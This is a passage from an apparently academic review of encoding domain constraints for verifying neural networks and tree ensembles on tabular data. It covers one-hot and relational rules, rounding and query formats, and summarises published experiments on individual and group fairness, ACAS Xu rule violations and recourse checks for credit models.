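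More refined verifiers track linear functions of the inputs instead of ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way and adds a MILP formulation for smaller networks. Linear bounds are tighter, but they can't prove the property here until the verifier separates the two categories, even if it also enforces z1 + z2 = 1. A linear upper bound that is correct at (0.5, 0.5) must be at least 0.3 there, so it must also be at least 0.3 at one of the two real categories.

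Boxes also poorly represent relational constraints, such as the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. If each count ranges from 0 to 50, the box contains 2,601 pairs, and 1,275 of them violate the rule. A change of variables can fix this, with the query taking open and closed accounts as inputs and computing the total as their sum in an extra linear layer in front of the network. Every point in the new box then satisfies the rule, although totals can now reach 100.

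### Separating the categories

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the choice between an exact constraint and a looser one for a yes/no field. The exact constraint is x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but each "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. The most common practice is therefore to allow the whole range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97.

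The simplest exact method is to run one query for each combination of categories. Each query fixes the one-hot entries, so the rest of the domain can be a box. Three loan purposes and two terms need six queries, but ten fields with five categories each need 5^10, or 9,765,625.

Branching often avoids checking every combination of categories. The verifier fixes one entry at a time and computes bounds after each step. In a one-hot field, setting z1 = 1 forces the other entries to 0, while setting z1 = 0 leaves them undecided. If the bounds show that the model refuses every 36-month loan whatever the purpose, the verifier doesn't need to check each purpose separately. In the worst case, branching still visits every combination. MILP solvers branch on 0/1 variables automatically, but a verifier built for boxes may need the analyst to supply the split.

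As with other rules, it makes sense to query the wider, relaxed domain first. The verifier then has to branch only if that query returns a counterexample with a fractional entry or times out.

### Logic gate networks as SAT problems

A logic gate network consists of gates such as AND and XOR, with two input bits each. A SAT solver takes clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "or", and searches for an assignment that satisfies them all. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses are (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

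For a loan with three purposes, the exactly-one rule becomes

(z1 ∨ z2 ∨ z3) ∧ (¬z1 ∨ ¬z2) ∧ (¬z1 ∨ ¬z3) ∧ (¬z2 ∨ ¬z3)

The first clause requires at least one purpose, and each of the others forbids one pair of purposes. Fractions such as (0.5, 0.5) can't arise because every variable is true or false. In this simple form, a field with k categories needs k(k − 1)/2 clauses to forbid every pair, so 50 categories need 1,225.

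Numbers need an encoding too, and Kresse and colleagues use a thermometer encoding, in which each number becomes a run of ones followed by zeros. With thresholds at 25, 35, 45 and 55, an age of 41 becomes 1100 because it is above the first two. The pattern 0100 would mean that someone is at least 35 but under 25. To exclude such patterns, the query includes a constraint that each bit after the first can be 1 only if the bit before it is 1. This constraint rules out almost all patterns in long encodings, since only 21 of the 1,048,576 patterns of 20 bits are valid.

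Kresse and colleagues limit how far a number may differ between the two records in a pair by requiring that if one record has bit k set, the other has bit k − ε set, where ε is the permitted number of steps. With ε = 1, the query compares the pattern 1100 with 1000, 1100 and 1110, so it compares a 41-year-old with anyone from 25 to 54. The bits don't contain enough information for a finer limit.

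Their input conditions cover single fields, not links between fields. Some links would be easy to add. If the fields for open and total accounts use the same thresholds, open ≤ total means that each bit of "open" implies the matching bit of "total". The instalment formula would be harder to add, because the analyst would have to work out which combinations of amount, rate and instalment ranges are possible and forbid the rest.

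### Rules that involve two records

Fairness and mutability queries usually contain two copies of the model, one per record. Devos and colleagues give every field a true/false switch that is on if the two records differ in that field and off otherwise. Requiring exactly one switch to be on makes the solver search for any field that changes the model's output on its own.

In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang and colleagues use the same variables for the unprotected fields of the two inputs being compared, and separate variables only for the protected fields. The unprotected fields therefore match without any equations. If age is protected and years of work cannot exceed age, the shared value for years of work cannot exceed either input's age. If there are several protected fields, the requirement that the protected values differ becomes an "or", since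 at least one of them has to differ.

Queries that contain two copies of the model can be slow to solve. Kumar wanted to prove that predicted risk never falls as shaking increases. The query with two copies of a 100-tree model took 480 seconds, while checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. The faster check is valid because a sum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing. However, it can fail to prove a true property if one tree's output falls and the others always compensate.

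### The instalment formula

Most relational constraints in the loan example are linear, but the instalment formula multiplies the amount L by a complicated function of the rate and term. Once the rate and term are fixed, that function becomes a constant. At 1% a month, the instalment I is 0.03321431·L over 36 months and 0.02224445·L over 60. If the rate is fixed but the term can vary, two lines are enough for amounts up to 40,000:

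|I − 0.03321431·L| ≤ 0.005 + 439·T60

|I − 0.02224445·L| ≤ 0.005 + 439·T36

Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities. For a 36-month loan, T60 is 0, so the first line fixes the instalment to within half a cent. The second line then allows an error of more than 439. The two instalments never differ by more than about 438.80 on such loans, so the second line has no effect.

If the lender offers a fixed list of rates, the query can treat each rate as a separate case. A hundred rates and two terms give 200 linear cases. If the rate can take any value, the analyst can divide its range into short intervals and bound the instalment in each by the formula's values at the two ends. Between 1.0% and 1.1% a month, for example, the instalment on a 36-month loan of 10,000 lies between 332.14 and 337.90. These bounds make the encoded domain slightly too wide, so a proof remains valid but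 the analyst must check any counterexample against the exact formula.

The instalment formula can also become part of the model. With the rate and term fixed, the query replaces the instalment with 0.03321431·L + e, where L is the loan amount and e is a rounding error between −0.005 and 0.005. The inputs are then L and e, whose ranges form a box, so verifiers that accept only boxes can handle an equality they could not otherwise express.

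### Raw units and normalised inputs

Engineers often rescale fields before a network reads them, commonly by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose open accounts have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 5, and total accounts have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12. An applicant with 12 open accounts out of 14 is valid, but the network reads 0.2 and −0.92. Applying "open ≤ total" to those numbers would exclude the applicant. If o and t are the rescaled values, the correct rule is

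11 + 5o ≤ 25 + 12t

Errors in one-hot fields can be worse. If 70% of loans run for 36 months and an engineer standardizes the two one-hot entries for loan term, a 36-month loan becomes (0.65, −0.65) and a 60-month loan becomes (−1.53, 1.53). Both pairs sum to 0. A query that restricts the entries to their standardized values but still requires a sum of 1 has an empty domain, so the verifier would prove any property.

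Huang and colleagues advise applying the constraints consistently in the rescaled units or converting them from the original ones. The easiest way to avoid mistakes is probably to add the rescaling to the model as its first layer, so that the whole query uses the original units of accounts, months and dollars. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes Vehicle, a specification language in which users state a property about the original objects and include the conversion to network inputs. A compiler then produces the low-level query.

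### Rounding differences

Many solvers use exact arithmetic, but deployed models use numbers of limited precision. Suppose a tree splits on a monthly rate below 0.01, and the solver returns a rate of 0.00999999999. As 32-bit numbers, that rate and the threshold are identical, so the model takes the other branch and the input is no longer a counterexample. Kumar converted the thresholds and inputs to 32-bit values in the encoding and ran every counterexample through the actual model. The encoding also had to include a constant that the XGBoost library stores separately from the trees, because leaving it out would shift every score.

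The order of operations can matter as well. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani average the trees by adding their outputs and then dividing, as the library they test does. Dividing each output first is equivalent in ordinary algebra but can give a slightly different result on a computer. Such differences can also make a proof fail in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites work that found inputs on which the real network violated a property that a verifier had proved in exact arithmetic.

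Domain rules can prevent some of these problems. If the lender sets rates in steps of 0.01 percentage points, a query with that rule can't return 0.00999999999. However, solvers may apply these rules with a tolerance. A MILP solver may accept 0.00001 as 0 for a 0/1 variable. In the instalment rule, the big constant of 439 multiplies that error to 0.0044, nearly doubling the permitted half cent. It is therefore safer to round the whole-number variables in a counterexample, check every rule again and rerun the model.

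In 2026, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly, allowing an error of 0.0001 only in the output constraints. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the input region may create a counterexample where none existed. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. For tabular data, this is another reason to write the half-cent tolerance into the instalment rule itself, since few or no 32-bit numbers may satisfy the strict equation.

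### How constraints affect the cost

Devos and colleagues note that finding an input for which a tree ensemble's output is positive is NP-complete even without domain constraints, which means no known method solves every such problem quickly. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^18 combinations of leaves. Verifying even simple neural networks is also NP-complete.

Constraints make the search smaller when they remove options early. Freezing a field replaces a variable with a constant, and a narrow range can make whole branches unreachable. But rules with many "or"s give the solver more cases to consider, and the rules can be the hardest part of the problem. Without domain rules, an analyst can verify a single tree by checking each leaf in turn, but if the fields are true or false and the rules can combine "and", "or" and "not" in any way, finding even one valid record is as hard as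 SAT, which is NP-complete.

Links between fields often affect how hard a query is to solve. Devos and colleagues observe that robustness is easier to check when the limit on change applies to each field separately, because the fields don't interact. A limit on the total change does link them, and they cite a result that, for some tree models, the type of limit changes the complexity class of the problem. Relational constraints also link fields. The number of rules alone isn't enough to predict whether they will speed up a query, so the practical test is to run the query with and without them.

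### What current tools and formats can express

VNN-LIB is the query format used in VNN-COMP. Its original version could describe only one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two records had to merge two copies of the model into one file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) criticise this workaround because the merged file is not the model people deploy and the solver can't share calculations between the two copies. The new version lets a query declare a second network equal to the first, so a fairness query can refer to both records directly.

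Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar, with "and", "or", addition, subtraction, multiplication and the usual comparisons. Suppose X[0] is the amount, X[1] the instalment, X[2] and X[3] the entries for 36 and 60 months, X[4] the open accounts and X[5] the total, all in raw units.

| Rule | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Open accounts do not outnumber total accounts | `(assert (<= X[4] X[5]))` |
| Exactly one term is active | `(assert (or (and (== X[2] 1.0) (== X[3] 0.0)) (and (== X[2] 0.0) (== X[3] 1.0))))` |
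| At 1% over 36 months, the instalment is not more than half a cent too high | `(assert (<= (- X[1] (* 0.03321431 X[0])) 0.005))` |

The grammar has no division or powers. Multiplying both sides of the instalment formula by its denominator, (1+R)^T − 1, removes the division, and repeated multiplication can replace a fixed power. Whole numbers are more awkward because a query can declare an input as integer or floating-point only for the entire list of numbers, not for single fields. If a model reads all its fields as one floating-point list, the query has to list the values a count can take, as "0 or 1 or 2" and so on.

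Ladner and colleagues say that the first version could not express properties with linear arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues say that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. They probably disagree because the first version had no formal syntax, so different tools accepted different queries. A rule such as open ≤ total may have worked in one verifier and failed in another.

A verifier may also be unable to handle a rule that can be written in a query. In the 2026 competition, most tools could process most of the new-format benchmarks, but they fell back to the old format when they encountered something they didn't recognise. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027. Until support is more uniform, analysts can test a tool on a tiny problem whose answer they know. For the network that computes min(z1, z2) − 0.2, a query for a positive score that allows only the two valid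 categories should return "unsatisfiable". If the tool returns (0.5, 0.5), it has treated the category rule as a range.

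## Verification experiments on fairness, robustness and safety rules

Boetius and colleagues ran the same fairness queries with and without domain rules, a comparison needed to measure how the rules affect a verdict. The queries come from the benchmark of FairSquare, an earlier verifier. The benchmark's three very small networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using inputs that imitate Adult, a public dataset of US census records. Two of the networks take age and years of education as inputs; one has a single hidden neuron and the other has two. The third also takes capital gain (profit from selling assets) and has two hidden neurons.

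The networks have to pass two fairness tests. Demographic parity requires the rate of "high salary" predictions for women to be at least 85% of the rate for men. Parity of qualified persons makes the same comparison only among people aged 18 or over.

The benchmark includes three probability distributions over people. In the first, the fields are independent and each has a normal distribution. The second uses a Bayesian network, in which the distribution of one field can depend on the values of others. The third adds the rule that years of education cannot exceed age. Combining three networks, three distributions and two tests gives 18 queries.

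### Clipping away negative ages

Normal distributions are unbounded, so the original benchmark gives some probability to negative ages. Boetius and colleagues first ran the queries unchanged, then clipped the distributions to realistic ranges and ran them again.

The verifier cuts the input space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's score in each. If the bounds guarantee the same answer throughout a box, the verifier adds the box's probability to a "yes" or "no" total. It splits the undecided boxes and repeats the process. The "yes" total is a lower limit on the approval rate, and one minus the "no" total is an upper limit.

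Suppose the verifier has narrowed women's rate to between 40% and 46%, and men's to between 50% and 52%. The ratio lies between 0.77 and 0.92, so it could still be above or below the required 0.85. If further splitting narrows the rates to 42–43% and 51–51.5%, the ratio is at most 0.84 and the network fails.

Clipping changed the outcome of four queries, all on the network that reads capital gain.

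| Test | Distribution | Original | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Bayesian network | Fair, 4 s | Unfair, 2 s |
| Demographic parity | Bayesian network, education ≤ age | Fair, 5 s | Unfair, 3 s |
| Qualified persons | Bayesian network | Fair, 40 s | Unfair, 2 s |
| Qualified persons | Bayesian network, education ≤ age | Fair, 56 s | No answer in 15 minutes |

On the clipped distributions, the verifier proved the other 14 queries fair. FairSquare had timed out on the original versions of exactly these four queries, so only the newer verifier has proved them fair.

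Negative ages cannot explain all of the changes, because the qualified-persons test already excludes everyone under 18 and one of its verdicts still flipped. Other unrealistic values, such as impossible capital gains or years of education, must have affected that query. Capital gain is a likely cause because the two networks that don't take it as an input kept their verdicts, but three networks are too few to be sure.

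Clipping usually made the verifier faster, cutting one query from 40 seconds to 2. The exception was the query that took 56 seconds without clipping and timed out with it. Boetius and colleagues found that its probability bounds converged very slowly, and two other ways of choosing splits also timed out. They suggest that the boundary between the network's two outputs is intricate in a region that the clipped distribution makes more likely. A smaller domain can therefore be harder to verify if it still contains the difficult region.

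### Adding one relational rule

Two of the benchmark's distributions differ only in one relational rule, that education cannot exceed age. Adding the rule didn't reverse any verdict. On the original distributions, the run with the rule took longer in all six pairs, for example 17 seconds instead of 11 and 56 instead of 40. On the clipped distributions, run times stayed the same or rose by about a second, except for the query that never finished.

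The extra time probably comes from how the query encodes the rule. When a sampled record had more years of education than the person's age, the original benchmark lowered the years of education to the age. Boetius and colleagues make the same correction in the layer they added in front of the network, rather than having the verifier exclude these records. The smaller of the two numbers equals age − max(0, age − education), which takes one more ReLU neuron to compute. This is a large addition to a network with two hidden neurons, and the verifier has to handle it even in regions where no record breaks the rule.

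In these runs the ranges mattered more than the relational rule, but that may not hold for other data. Realistic ranges for working adults already exclude nearly all inputs with more years of education than years of life, so the rule excludes little more. The loan instalment formula, by contrast, excludes almost every combination of amount, rate and instalment.

### Larger census models

Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from about 100,000 records in 2018 US census data. It starts with sex as the only input and adds one field at a time, up to eight. For each set of fields, they trained a network with ten hidden neurons and checked demographic parity between the sexes.

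| Fields | Possible records | Run time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s | Unfair |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s | Unfair |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s | Unfair |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s | Unfair |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s | Unfair |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s | Unfair |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s | Unfair |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | Over an hour | None |

The first verdict is easy to confirm by hand, because the one-field network predicts a high income for every man and for no woman, so the ratio is zero. For networks with up to three fields, trying every record was faster than using the verifier.

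The verifier enforces categorical and integer constraints in this benchmark. It splits one-hot fields one category at a time and discards the branch with no category, because that branch has zero probability.

A Bayesian network fitted to the data links the fields, with no explicit rules. It makes unusual combinations unlikely, but only roughly. For instance, marital status depends on age through three bands (17–34, 35–59 and 60–95), so, other things equal, the network treats a 17-year-old as being as likely to be divorced as a 34-year-old. This gives divorced teenagers too much weight in the approval rates, although it might not be enough to change a verdict.

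Boetius and colleagues also ran verification on 20 networks of different shapes, using the four-field data. Only two passed the fairness test, and accuracy did not indicate which ones would, since all 20 had a test accuracy of 74% or 75%. Size was also a poor guide. The two that passed each had a single layer, one with 2,000 neurons and the other with 3,000, while similar networks with 1,000 and 4,000 neurons failed.

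### Pairwise fairness with ranges only

Biswas and Rajan prefer individual fairness to a comparison of approval rates between groups, because equal amounts of discrimination in two groups can cancel out and hide inconsistent treatment of individuals. Boetius and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy individual fairness trivially by removing the protected field. The model might still discriminate through correlated fields. Checks of group and individual fairness detect different failures, so a model that passes one still needs the other.

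Biswas and Rajan tested their verifier, Fairify, in 2022 on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Most of the networks came from Kaggle and the rest from earlier papers. They used three public datasets: German Credit (1,000 borrowers), Bank Marketing (45,000 clients of a Portuguese bank) and Adult (32,561 people). The only domain rules were the ranges found in the training data, and no rule linked one field to another.

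The ordinary approach, which gives the whole query to an SMT solver, settled only one network in 30 hours. Fairify divides the domain into boxes and, for each box, removes the neurons that can never switch on, which shrinks the network without changing its outputs in that box. Biswas and Rajan allowed 30 minutes for each network and 100 seconds for each attempt to solve a box.

Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of the 25 networks and left six undecided. Given an hour and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three of those six. It proved many individual boxes fair, but didn't prove any network fair over its whole domain.

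| Network | Neurons | Boxes in the domain | Proved fair | With a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing 6 | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 |
| German Credit 3 | 23 | 201 | 6 | 195 |
| German Credit 4 | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 |
| Adult 9 | 12 | 16,000 | 342 | 399 |

These counts do not measure how many people a network treats unfairly, because a single bad pair puts a box in the last column and some boxes may contain no real people. Fairify examined only 741 boxes for Adult 9, under 5% of the domain, which was the highest coverage of any Adult network.

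If a box remains unsolved, Fairify also removes neurons that never switched on in 1,000 simulated runs. Such a neuron might still switch on for some other input, so a proof that depends on this step applies only to the reduced network, and a counterexample has to be rerun on the original network to check that it holds there. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network, which lost no accuracy in their tests.

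The boxes can also restrict which pairs the solver compares. In the one-hour run on a Bank Marketing network, no box was more than 10 units wide, and age was the protected field. As published, the algorithm divides age into boxes too, so it compares two people only if their ages fall in the same ten-year band. Counterexamples found this way are still valid, but even if every box were proved fair, the network might treat a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old differently.

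### A counterexample with two education levels

Biswas and Rajan print one pair of records that a 71-neuron network treats differently. The pair comes from a region of the Adult data with ages from 80 to 89 and working weeks of 51 to 60 hours. The person in the example is 89 and works 59 hours a week, which is rare but possible.

The education fields are a bigger problem because Adult stores each person's education twice, as a category and as a number for the same level. The box allows ten category codes and six numbers, which makes 60 combinations. Each category has its own number, so at most six of the 60 can be valid.

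The printed records have education category code 9 and education number 14. Number 14 is a master's degree, but code 9 is a bachelor's degree if the codes follow alphabetical order, as common software assigns them. In that case, the records would contradict themselves and the counterexample would be spurious.

The network may still be unfair, because Fairify found counterexamples in 16 of the 23 boxes it examined, and some of those input pairs may be valid. Adding the rule would also take little computation, because the query could compute the number from the category and would then have one fewer field to search.

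A relaxed version of the query has a similar gap. It tests whether a network is fair with respect to race when the two people may also differ in marital status. The query holds fixed Adult's separate field for household role, which has values such as "husband" and "wife", so the solver can compare a married husband with a husband who has never married. Fairify reached a verdict on 21 or 22 of the 25 networks in each set of relaxed queries, but the counterexamples need checking before anyone treats them as evidence of discrimination.

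### Searching one path at a time

Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same 25 networks to evaluate PyFair and the testing tool it builds on, PyCT. The method runs a network on an actual input and records which neurons activate. It then uses an SMT solver to find another input that activates a different set of neurons, and repeats this until the network's prediction changes.

The paper lists the rules a valid query must satisfy: upper and lower limits for numbers, lists of allowed values for whole numbers and categories, and exactly one active entry in each one-hot field. It warns that without these rules the solver may return combinations outside the intended domain. None of the rules links different fields, and the paper doesn't give the limits used for each network.

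PyCT starts from a given record and changes only its protected field. From up to 1,500 starting records per network, it found unfair pairs in 23 of the 25 networks. Huang and colleagues compare this with Fairify's 19, but Fairify was limited to 30 minutes, while one successful PyCT run took about ten hours. Fairify's own one-hour runs found unfair pairs in three of the five networks where PyCT had succeeded and the 30-minute runs had not. Together, the two tools found unfair pairs in every network except one German Credit model with 138 neurons.

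Starting from given records should produce fewer spurious counterexamples. If the starting record is real, its unprotected fields are consistent with each other, and only the changed field can introduce a contradiction. Most of the starting records are probably real, but some may not be, because German Credit has only 1,000 records and a set of 1,500 must contain repeats or records from elsewhere.

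On the German Credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify found counterexamples in two of its 201 boxes, while PyCT tried 1,500 starting records over more than 14 hours and found none. At least one of Fairify's counterexamples applies to the original network, because only one box needed the riskier kind of pruning. Unfair treatment may be rare among valid records, or it may occur only on records that can't exist. Checking Fairify's counterexamples against rules that link the fields would help show which.

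PyFair joins two copies of the network so that the solver can choose both records freely. Several protected fields can therefore differ at once. PyFair found unfair pairs in 15 of 17 networks, and the successful runs took between 10 seconds and more than 11 hours. On the Adult dataset, race, age and sex could all change while the other fields stayed the same. Without a rule linking sex to household role, one of the two records can list a woman's household role as husband.

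Huang and colleagues also tested three Adult networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias. In random samples, changing the protected fields altered the prediction for 9.3% of records before retraining and for 1.0% to 2.6% afterwards. PyFair still found an unfair pair in every retrained network, and one such pair is enough to refute individual fairness, however rare these pairs are.

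Proofs were much harder to get. Huang and colleagues made five German Credit networks fair with respect to age by setting every weight on the age input to zero. Such a network cannot respond to age, so it is fair on any domain, and checking that those weights are zero is enough to prove it. PyFair proved fairness within 30 minutes for only two of the five, the networks with 23 and 24 neurons. One proof took 40 seconds and the other took 1,798, just under the limit. Missing domain rules cannot explain the three failures, because these networks have no counterexamples in any domain.

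### Logic gate networks

Kresse and colleagues (2025) had more success with proofs by changing the type of model. Their networks have three layers of 50 to 300 logic gates each, and a SAT solver checks them. They trained five networks of each size on each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Fields | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 7 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 |
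| COMPAS | 60,798 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult, five income bands | 195,665 | 7 | 5 |

The queries require both records to have valid category and number encodings, but include no rules linking fields. Each numeric field is divided into at most 20 ranges, or five for German Credit. The model receives the same age input for two people whose ages fall in the same range, so a proof covers them even if their exact ages differ.

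The property applies only if the model is confident about at least one of the two records. Each class has its own group of output bits, and confidence is the winning class's share of all the bits that are on. If 18 bits are on for "approve" and 6 for "refuse", the confidence is 18/24, or 75%. The verifier searches for the lowest confidence threshold above which changing the protected field never changes the answer.

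Kresse and colleagues found such thresholds for every network within eight hours, except for German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Every query took less than 10 seconds for two example networks, a COMPAS model with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit model with 50. The German Credit model was fair with respect to age at any level of confidence. Queries took longer near the threshold, where counterexamples are about to appear or disappear.

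If the encoded domain contains every valid record, missing rules can make these thresholds too high but never too low. Suppose a model gives different answers, at 90% confidence, to two borrowers who differ only in sex and whose records each impossibly list 20 open accounts out of 14 in total. The threshold must then be at least 90%, even if no valid pair gets different answers above 70% confidence. The higher threshold is still safe to use, but it leaves more applicants without a guarantee.

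These results don't show that logic gates are easier to verify than the networks in Fairify's benchmark. The property is weaker because it ignores cases in which the model has low confidence about both records. The Adult models also take 7 fields as input instead of 13, which makes the search smaller and leaves fewer ways for two fields to contradict each other.

### How often a safety rule fails

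Some uses require knowing how often a model breaks a rule. Boetius and colleagues measured this for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input, including the distance between the aircraft and their speeds, and recommends a turn or indicates that the way is clear. They checked the rule that "clear" must not be the network's lowest-ranked option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

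The encoded domain sets an allowed range for each feature, and every point within those ranges is equally likely. For one network, the verifier bounded the share of inputs that break the rule.

| Time allowed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17% | 2.92% |
| 1 minute | 0.61% | 2.26% |
| 1 hour | 1.12% | 1.75% |

An older tool took almost nine hours to compute the exact share, 1.43%. After ten seconds, the lower limit was already above zero, which was enough to show that the network breaks the rule somewhere in the box. Boetius and colleagues did not account for rounding errors in these calculations, and such errors matter most when the lower limit is very close to zero.

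The 1.43% is a share of the input box, and real flights don't spread evenly over that box. The failure rate in service could be far lower if most failures involve combinations of speed and direction that aircraft never reach, or far higher if they cluster around common manoeuvres. The same caution applies to the shares of unfair inputs that Zhao, Toda and Kitamura estimate for tree ensembles.

### Valid records that the training data barely cover

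In Kumar's 2026 study of ground movement in earthquakes, some of the inputs that broke the study's rules were within physical ranges but in regions with little training data. These are a different kind of doubtful counterexample from a loan with two purposes, but they can look just as odd, and an analyst may be tempted to dismiss them in the same way.

However, these counterexamples are valid because an unusual combination of soil, slope and shaking can occur, just as a 97-year-old can apply for a loan. Engineers may need the prediction most when the next earthquake is unlike earlier ones.

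Here the developers need to work on the model itself. They can collect more data for such sites, or require during training that predicted risk never falls as shaking increases. They can also prove the rule only for familiar sites and have the system refer all others to an engineer.

### Running the same query twice

Of the four studies, only the one by Boetius and colleagues ran a query both with and without a domain rule. Those by Biswas, Huang, Kresse and their colleagues fixed a domain at the start and reported what the solver found in it. Their results show that the networks violate the properties being checked on some inputs in those domains, but not how many of the verdicts would stay the same under stricter rules.

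For individual fairness, much of the missing comparison would take little computation. A proof over the wide domain still holds when the omitted rules are added, so it needs no second run. If there is a counterexample, an analyst can check both records against those rules, and the counterexample stands if both satisfy them. The solver has to run again with the rules added only if every known pair fails this check.

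Biswas and Rajan published all the counterexamples that Fairify generated, so anyone could start by checking the pairs from the Adult dataset for mismatched education fields. Approval rates can't be checked this way, because impossible records can raise or lower them. Researchers have to run the whole query again, as Boetius and colleagues did.

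## Recourse and explanation checks under feature constraints

A refused applicant has recourse if at least one feasible change would lead to approval. Recourse verification checks whether such a change exists by searching the records the applicant could reach from their current one for a record that the model approves. Because one such record is enough to establish recourse, an encoded domain that is too wide can make recourse appear where there is none, by including an approved record that the applicant can't reach.

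Suppose a model reads three yes/no fields. Field a is 1 if the applicant has defaulted on a loan before, b is 1 if they have a guarantor, and c is 1 if they have a savings account. The model approves when b + c − 2a ≥ 1. An applicant with the record (1, 0, 0) can find a guarantor or open a savings account, but cannot erase the default.

| (a, b, c) | b + c − 2a | Decision | Within the applicant's reach? |
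|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −2 | Refuse | Yes, current record |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | Refuse | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | −1 | Refuse | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | Refuse | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Refuse | No |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Approve | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Approve | No |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | Approve | No |

The model rejects all four reachable records, so this applicant has no recourse. A search that allows feature a to change would find (0, 1, 0) and report that the applicant can get a loan. That record is valid, so only comparing the record with the original would reveal the mistake.

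When a check wrongly reports that recourse exists, nobody has a reason to look further. Rules that are too strict cause the opposite error. If an analyst froze b and c as well, the check would report no recourse for the person at (0, 0, 0), even though that person only has to open a savings account.

### Building the reachable set

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, list every record a person can reach, which they call the reachable set, and run the model on each one. An analyst first writes the domain rules, including any side effects of a change. For example, adding two years of account history also makes the applicant two years older, even though nobody can choose to change their age.

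A MILP solver then finds the smallest change that obeys all the rules. The program adds the resulting record to the set, forbids that change and runs the solver again. When the solver finds no further change, the set is complete. For (1, 0, 0), the program finds three new records and stops.

Reachable sets grow quickly because every independent yes/no field doubles their size. Kothari and colleagues therefore split the fields into groups, with no rule linking fields in different groups, and list the possibilities for each group separately. With five groups of four yes/no fields, the solver has to find at most 80 partial records. The full set contains every combination of these partial records, so the model may still have to score a very large number of records.

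The check has three possible answers.

- **Yes:** the model approves at least one reachable record.
- **No:** the set is complete and the model refuses every record in it.
- **Abstain:** the set is incomplete and the model refuses every record found so far.

The reachable set depends on the rules and the applicant's record, but not on the model. A lender can therefore build each applicant's set once and use it to compare any number of models, without access to the models' internals.

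A model's error rate sometimes shows that an applicant has recourse, without anyone running the model on the applicant's reachable set. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and 50 of them have records in that set. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50 records, so the applicant has recourse.

An audit's finding that a person has no recourse is stronger evidence than a finding that they do. Kothari and colleagues use rules meant to apply to everyone, but individuals face further limits, such as knowing nobody who would act as a guarantor. Adding these limits can rule out recourse the audit found, but can't create recourse where it found none. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the audit to flag models that leave people without recourse, not to certify that a model is safe.

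### How many refused applicants have no recourse

Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three credit datasets after grouping continuous fields into bands. The table shows the share of refused applicants for whom no reachable record led to approval.

| Dataset | Applicants | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
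| German Credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked borrowers about equally well, both with a test AUC of 0.79 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A lender could therefore choose XGBoost and leave a smaller share of refused applicants without recourse while losing almost no accuracy. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, but its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the other two models.

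These shares depend on rules that Kothari and colleagues call indisputable, but some of the rules are debatable. Their German Credit rules hold the loan amount and term fixed, although an applicant could ask for a smaller or shorter loan. Their FICO rules hold an external risk score fixed, although it would probably improve as the applicant's finances did. Both choices shrink the reachable sets, so some people counted as having no recourse may have it.

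They also tested two existing tools that suggest actions to refused applicants. One, AR, works only for linear models and enforces rules on single fields but not links between fields. For the logistic regression on the FICO data, they varied the rules set for AR.

| Method and rules | Refused applicants offered an action | Offered an impossible action |
|---|---|---|
| AR with ranges, whole numbers and frozen fields | 99.9% | 95.5% |
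| AR with one-way rules added | 85.9% | 41.1% |
| Reachable sets with all rules | 77.8% | 0% |

With only the simplest rules, AR offered an action to nearly every refused applicant, including almost all of the 22.2% who had no recourse. Most of the others could have taken some action to get approved, but AR suggested one they couldn't take. One-way rules removed many of these errors. The rest came from links between fields, such as the rule that someone with at least two revolving accounts carrying a balance must have at least two revolving accounts.

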